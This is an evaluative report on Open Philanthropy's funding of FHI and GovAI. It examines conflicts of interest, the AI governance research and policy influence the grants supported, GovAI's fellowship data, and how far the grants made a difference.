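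GovAI replied that it would continue to study regulation. It said that most of its policy work so far had been "(small c) conservative" and that it had seldom taken a position on whether there should be more or less regulation. It had not yet decided how to manage conflicts of interest, but thought that people with a clear conflict would probably have to stay out of the relevant decisions. It was aiming for a board without a majority from industry, policy or academia. It expected that most of its collaborators would have employers elsewhere and that it would not manage them closely.

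The point about past work does not really answer the objection, because one would also expect an organisation with a conflict of interest to be reluctant to say whether companies need more regulation. Recusal is a better safeguard, but it works best for decisions identifiable in advance, such as whether to publish a ranking of AI companies. It is less effective for the choice of research topics, which an influential founder can affect through ordinary conversation.

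GovAI's later arrangements were stricter than its original plan. By the relaunch, Garfinkel was running the organisation and Dafoe was no longer a co-leader. Its conflict-of-interest policy gave the director final authority over most decisions. People with moderate or strong conflicts had to withdraw from a decision, and those with strong conflicts also could not share their opinions on it. The policy listed Dafoe's two roles as a reason for care. But he chaired the advisory board, which was due to become GovAI's governing board, so the conflict did not fully end until he left in 2024.

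Two other advisers also had roles at an AI company. Toner and McCauley were directors of OpenAI when GovAI relaunched and remained so until November 2023. Their position differed from Dafoe's because they oversaw OpenAI's nonprofit parent rather than working for the business. Even so, three of GovAI's five advisers had duties to companies that its research might affect. None of the current directors is known to work for an AI developer, although GovAI's *Team* page lists Dafoe and three other people from DeepMind among 22 affiliates.

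In 2023 several GovAI researchers co-wrote a paper that considered licences for developers of the most advanced AI. This is some evidence against the fear that GovAI would avoid regulation, but it isn't conclusive, because licensing can also suit large companies able to afford it.

GovAI has been more cautious about money from industry than about people from industry. Under its policy, it refuses donations that might compromise its independence and "does not currently accept donations from for-profit organisations". It did not adopt the permanent ban that the commenter had asked for. He also asked about one of the donors GovAI had thanked for supporting its work in 2021. GovAI removed the donor's name, explaining that the donor wished to be anonymous, and said the donor was a nonprofit whose money came from outside the AI industry. Outsiders cannot check this, and GovAI has had other anonymous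 donors since.

### Personal ties between funder and recipients

Cotra was a researcher at Open Philanthropy while she sat on GovAI's advisory board. Open Philanthropy granted GovAI at least $5.6 million during that period, including the large awards of December 2021 and May 2023. Her role was public, but Open Philanthropy did not mention it in its notice for the December grant, and GovAI's conflict-of-interest policy discussed Dafoe's position but not hers.

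Toner had worked at Open Philanthropy before she became an adviser to GovAI. Nick Beckstead, who investigated the early grants, had been a research fellow at FHI before he joined Open Philanthropy, so he was judging his former colleagues' case for funding.

Ties like these are common in a small field, and they have advantages for a funder. Beckstead knew FHI's research well, and a seat on GovAI's board could give Open Philanthropy a closer view of the organisation than a grant application would. This matters because Open Philanthropy had found it hard to know its grantees well enough to hold them to account. But people who have worked with a group, or helped to run it, may judge it too kindly. Beckstead's history at FHI did not stop him from seeing its faults, and his 2017 write-up contained serious criticisms. The later notices for GovAI contain no assessment, so readers cannot tell from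 them whether Open Philanthropy's ties to GovAI affected its judgement.

Public questions about GovAI's independence have focused much more on DeepMind and the anonymous donor than on Open Philanthropy. The commenter who raised both subjects also suggested that GovAI require unanimous board approval for money from outside effective altruism, a rule that would not have applied to Open Philanthropy's grants.

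## What the grants supported in research and training

### What Open Philanthropy wanted

Open Philanthropy set out its aims most fully in *Our AI governance grantmaking so far*, a post from around the end of 2020. It opens with a success in nuclear security. In 1991, researchers funded by the Carnegie and MacArthur foundations studied what might happen to Soviet nuclear weapons as the country broke up. One of them, Ash Carter, briefed Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar, then helped draft a law that paid for dismantling more than 7,600 warheads. Open Philanthropy hoped that work on AI might also lead to effective policy, but accepted that perhaps none of its grants would achieve as much.

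Open Philanthropy's main concern was "transformative AI", which it defined as software that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. It didn't know which policies would help. For example, stricter rules in the United States and Europe might prevent a catastrophe, or they might push development towards countries with lower safety standards.

Open Philanthropy used a calculation to explain why this mattered. Suppose a $1 million grant has a 40 percent chance of producing 100 units of benefit and otherwise does nothing. The expected benefit is 40 units, at $25,000 each. If the grant also has a 20 percent chance of doing 100 units of harm, the expected benefit falls to 20 units, and each one costs $50,000. A funder that makes grants with a low chance of success can tolerate many that achieve nothing, but far fewer that do harm.

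This reasoning led Open Philanthropy to favour research into which goals were worth pursuing, and it cited its GovAI grants as an example. It also wanted to find and support capable people who might enter the field, and again cited GovAI as an example.

In the post, Open Philanthropy guessed that AI governance received more than 90 percent of the gifts supporting Dafoe and of GovAI's 2020 grant, but less than 35 percent of FHI's general support in 2017 and its large award in 2018. If these guesses are right, less than $5 million of the $14.2 million in FHI's two main grants paid for AI governance. The rest supported work such as biosecurity and the study of existential risk, perhaps including some of the research behind *The Precipice*, a 2020 book by FHI's Toby Ord. According to Sandberg, Britain's prime minister quoted the book at the UN General Assembly.

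### Research at FHI

Dafoe's *AI Governance: A Research Agenda* came out in 2018, the year after he joined FHI. He divided the subject into the technical landscape (how fast AI might advance, and which abilities would matter most), politics (how governments and companies might compete or cooperate) and ideal governance (which institutions people would choose if they could design them freely). The agenda contains more questions than findings, and it was valuable because it gave political scientists, economists and lawyers specific problems to work on. GovAI says the agenda "helped define and shape the nascent field".

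FHI had mostly studied AI systems that might cause harm without anyone intending it. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2018 report that grew out of an FHI workshop, dealt with deliberate harm by people using AI. The report covered computer hacking, physical attacks with drones and other machines, and political manipulation. It predicted that AI would make familiar attacks cheaper and some new ones possible, and it urged researchers to consider misuse before publishing their work.

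In the same year, Jeffrey Ding published *Deciphering China's AI Dream*, a study of China's national strategy. He estimated that the country's overall AI capability was about half that of the United States. Sandberg credits him with correcting several common misconceptions about competition between the two countries.

Under the windfall clause, a proposal published in 2020, an AI company would promise in advance to give away a substantial part of its profits if they became extremely large relative to the world economy. Making this promise early should have a low expected cost because such profits still look unlikely, but a company that already has them would be much harder to persuade. According to GovAI's *Annual Report 2020*, the project inspired an initiative on shared prosperity at the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit whose members include technology companies and civil society groups.

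In *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, another paper from 2020, Dafoe and his co-authors argued that AI researchers should work deliberately on systems that can cooperate and help people to cooperate, in matters from driving to arms control. GovAI says the paper led to a $15 million foundation for the subject, a larger sum than FHI's entire 2018 award.

### Research at GovAI after Oxford

GovAI's research became more practical after it left the university, partly because governments had begun to ask for help. Several of its researchers co-wrote a 2023 paper on the most capable general-purpose models, *Frontier AI Regulation*. *Frontier AI Regulation* argues that these models need regulation because they are hard to control. Dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, developers cannot reliably prevent misuse after release, and the abilities can spread quickly to other developers. The paper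 therefore proposes safety standards, a duty to register and report to the government, and enforcement, possibly including licences. It also discusses the costs of regulation.

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) argued that governments can regulate computing power more easily than data or algorithms, because they can detect the large facilities that use it, deny chips to particular buyers and count the chips sold, and because only a few companies make the most advanced chips. According to GovAI's summary, the paper also warned that badly designed controls could threaten privacy, damage the economy and concentrate power. Governments had already started to use computing power as a policy tool, so the paper helped develop an existing idea.

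In some of its 2025 research, GovAI quantified questions that people had mostly argued about in general terms. Luca Righetti studied what tests of AI models' ability to help with dangerous biology imply about the risk of an attack. In his model, if AI enables an additional 10 percent of science graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza and also helps them plan an attack, the annual chance that a lone attacker causes an epidemic rises from 0.15 percent to 1 percent. That is equivalent to 12,000 additional expected deaths a year. Six subject experts and five experienced forecasters reviewed the work and gave similar central estimates, but with a lot of uncertainty.

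Amelia Michael compared the cost of a hypothetical 100-megawatt data centre in the United States and in the United Arab Emirates. The totals were similar, which suggests that American companies want to build in the Emirates because of subsidies or other considerations, not lower costs. She described the estimates as provisional because no one had yet built a data centre of that size in the Emirates. GovAI also reports that, in a randomised trial, AI tools raised productivity by 34 to 140 percent on most of the legal tasks tested.

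### Use by governments and companies

The clearest example of influence is in the European Union. GovAI's Markus Anderljung was a vice-chair in the drafting of the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which explains how companies can meet their obligations under the AI Act. He shared the work with many others.

In Britain, GovAI lent staff to the government's technology department and worked with the AI Security Institute on "safety cases". These are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. GovAI also gave some AI companies feedback on their safety frameworks, the policies that set out which risks a company will not accept.

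According to GovAI, *Frontier AI Regulation* was a source for expert testimony to both houses of the US Congress and for the interim version of an international scientific report on AI safety. A 2023 study of the risks and benefits of releasing powerful models openly was due to be the basis for a report by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries.

Most of this evidence shows that officials and companies had access to GovAI's work, and much less of it shows that the work changed their decisions. In the case that Open Philanthropy admired, Nunn himself said that Carter's report had an "astounding effect" on senators, who built a consensus within weeks. A citation in testimony is much weaker evidence, because an expert can cite a paper to support a view they already hold.

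### Training

FHI's main training route was the Research Scholars Programme, which began in 2018. Scholars spent two years at the institute and could explore different subjects before settling on one. Sandberg describes the programme as FHI's remedy for the narrowness of many job applicants. Open Philanthropy gave $4.7 million for the programme in 2020 and 2021, on top of the money in the 2018 award. The first part was for hiring future scholars, according to Open Philanthropy's *Future of Humanity Institute — Research Scholars Programme*.

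FHI also began funding doctoral students in 2018. They came from departments across Oxford, including law, engineering, clinical medicine and zoology. Part of the 2018 award paid for scholarships, and Good Ventures lists a later grant for more scholarships. Sandberg writes that the junior researchers "have gone on to great things" and mentions several new nonprofits, but this is a colleague's impression rather than a systematic record.

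GovAI has published more data about its programmes. Its largest programme is the seasonal fellowship, in which newcomers spend three months on a supervised research project, attend seminars and meet people who work in the field.

| Year | Seasonal fellows | Applicants | Applicants per place |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 2022 | 12 | | |
| 2023 | 24 | 670 | 28 |
| 2024 | 36 | 9,700 | 269 |
| 2025 | 81 | 18,000 | 222 |

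The figures for 2025 are approximate because GovAI's annual report gives 81 fellows in the body but 74 in the director's introduction, without explaining the difference. The selection rates are also approximate, since people may apply in one year for a place in the next. Even so, GovAI went from accepting about one applicant in 28 to fewer than one in 200. Such a low rate lets GovAI choose very able people, which makes it harder to tell how much of their later success is due to the fellowship.

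People who want more time at GovAI can become Research Scholars, who hold one-year visiting posts. There were 14 in 2024 and 15 in 2025. Some spend part of the year in government or at the OECD, and GovAI has kept others on as permanent researchers. It also runs a part-time online course on AI policy, which 16 people completed in 2025. GovAI is now recruiting for the summer 2027 fellowship, which has a separate track for work other than research.

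The programmes can lead into one another. Lennart Heim, for example, arrived as a seasonal fellow with limited experience, became a Research Scholar and then a staff researcher, and went on to RAND, an American research organisation. GovAI says he was a leading figure in the field within two years. He was also a main author on the paper about computing power. Other alumni have joined the UK's AI Security Institute, the EU's AI Office, the US Department of Commerce, think tanks, and AI companies including Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic.

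About 60 percent of fellowship alumni had a longer-term job in AI governance a year after finishing. GovAI says the others were mostly in graduate school, temporary jobs or other fields, including technical AI safety. The 60 percent figure is more useful than success stories, which can be misleading because an organisation chooses its best ones, but it does not separate alumni in government from those at AI companies. The difference could matter by Open Philanthropy's reasoning, because someone who joins a company might make it more careful or might help it build dangerous systems sooner.

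GovAI's list of affiliates is even less representative, because it covers only people who still have a formal connection with GovAI. It includes Jade Leung, who helped found GovAI, worked at OpenAI and is now chief technology officer of the AI Security Institute, but it leaves out most former fellows and probably nearly all of those who left the field. The most important missing group is the applicants whom GovAI narrowly rejected. If many of them also found jobs in AI governance within a year, the 60 percent figure would be much less impressive.

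### What the dates rule out

In 2009, Bostrom began the project that became *Superintelligence*. He published the book in 2014, two years before Open Philanthropy's first grant to FHI, so Open Philanthropy cannot take credit for it. The book may have influenced the funding, since Beckstead cited it as a reason to support the institute.

The reports on malicious use and on China appeared after the general support grant of March 2017 but before the award of July 2018. The earlier grant may have contributed a little to them, although most of it was for reserves. The 2018 award can only have helped with what came later, such as promoting the findings or keeping the researchers at FHI.

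Dafoe's agenda is much more closely connected to the grants. Open Philanthropy's 2017 gifts to Yale supported his work at FHI, so they probably helped pay for the time he spent writing it. "The Windfall Clause" came out after both of FHI's main grants, and the 2018 grant had set aside money for AI governance staff. The first grant in GovAI's own name came shortly after the paper was published, so it cannot have paid for it.

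One small grant, for the workshop in September 2022, was on the same subject as the paper on computing power. By 2023 GovAI also had the field-building grant and the first of its large general support grants. Since Open Philanthropy probably supplied at least half of GovAI's money in these years, it is reasonable to give it some credit for most of the later research. But general support makes it impossible to match a particular study with a particular payment.

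### Who else paid and who else wrote

Other funders also supported the research. FHI researchers won $1.8 million in 2015 from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technology. The European Research Council later gave FHI €2 million for a project on decisions under uncertainty. GovAI thanked both organisations and Open Philanthropy for supporting its work in 2020.

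However, Open Philanthropy lists grants to the Future of Life Institute in every year from 2015 to 2018, so some of the money the institute gave may have originally come from Open Philanthropy.

Many of the authors had other employers. *The Windfall Clause* had six authors, and GovAI listed three of them under OpenAI, GitHub and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, though some may have moved there after doing the work. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* had eight, six of them at DeepMind, which presumably paid for most of the time that went into it. Open Philanthropy should not get all the credit for the $15 million foundation that followed.

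GovAI's publication lists include work in which its own researchers played a small part. The 2020 list, for example, includes a report on trustworthy AI development that OpenAI researchers led. Of its 59 authors, three were GovAI researchers and six were affiliates. Counting publications without checking who wrote them could therefore overstate what the grants paid for.

The same problem affects the training programmes. *Alumni outcomes*, published by ERA, another AI fellowship, features a former fellow who describes her time there as a turning point. She was later a Research Scholar at GovAI and now works at Microsoft, so both programmes can count her as a success. Several people from Dafoe's early team moved to CSET, another Open Philanthropy grantee. Open Philanthropy would double-count the value of their work if it credited that work to both grants.

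### The counterfactual effect

The case that the grants made a large difference is strongest for the first few years, when few donors were interested in AI governance. At the end of 2020, Open Philanthropy still said that relatively few people in the field shared its focus on transformative AI. According to Sandberg, FHI was the field's main institutional base. Without the grants, Dafoe might have stayed at Yale, with a smaller group and without FHI's other researchers around him.

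This early support became more valuable when governments suddenly took an interest in AI in 2023, because GovAI already had researchers who had studied regulation and computing power for years. A new group with the same budget could not have gained that experience in a few months.

There are also good reasons to think the effect was smaller. Dafoe started his Yale group in 2016, before Open Philanthropy's gifts, so he would probably have worked on the subject without them. Sandberg concedes that for many of FHI's topics, associates outside the institute "contributed the lion's share of field building". DeepMind and OpenAI had their own reasons to study how governments might regulate AI. If Open Philanthropy had not funded FHI, it might have funded similar work elsewhere, as it did at CSET.

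The only direct survey evidence comes from GovAI itself. In its first comprehensive survey of fellowship alumni, in 2024, the average respondent estimated that the three-month fellowship had advanced their career by a year and increased their future impact by 50 percent. GovAI does not give a response rate. Former fellows who left the field may have been less likely to answer, and people are poor judges of how their lives would have gone otherwise. Respondents may also feel grateful to a programme that paid them and introduced them to future employers.

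Even taken at face value, the survey suggests that many fellows would have entered the field anyway. If each of the 36 fellows in 2024 gained one year, the programme added 36 years of work, which is worth having but far less than 36 careers. The reported increase in impact would add to this, but it is harder to interpret because GovAI does not say how respondents measured it.

GovAI could produce much better evidence with little effort. It has built a database of what its alumni did after the fellowship, and it has the names of thousands of applicants it rejected. It could track the finalists and compare those who just got in with those who just missed. The two groups should be similar in ability and motivation, so a difference in their later careers would be a fair estimate of the fellowship's effect.
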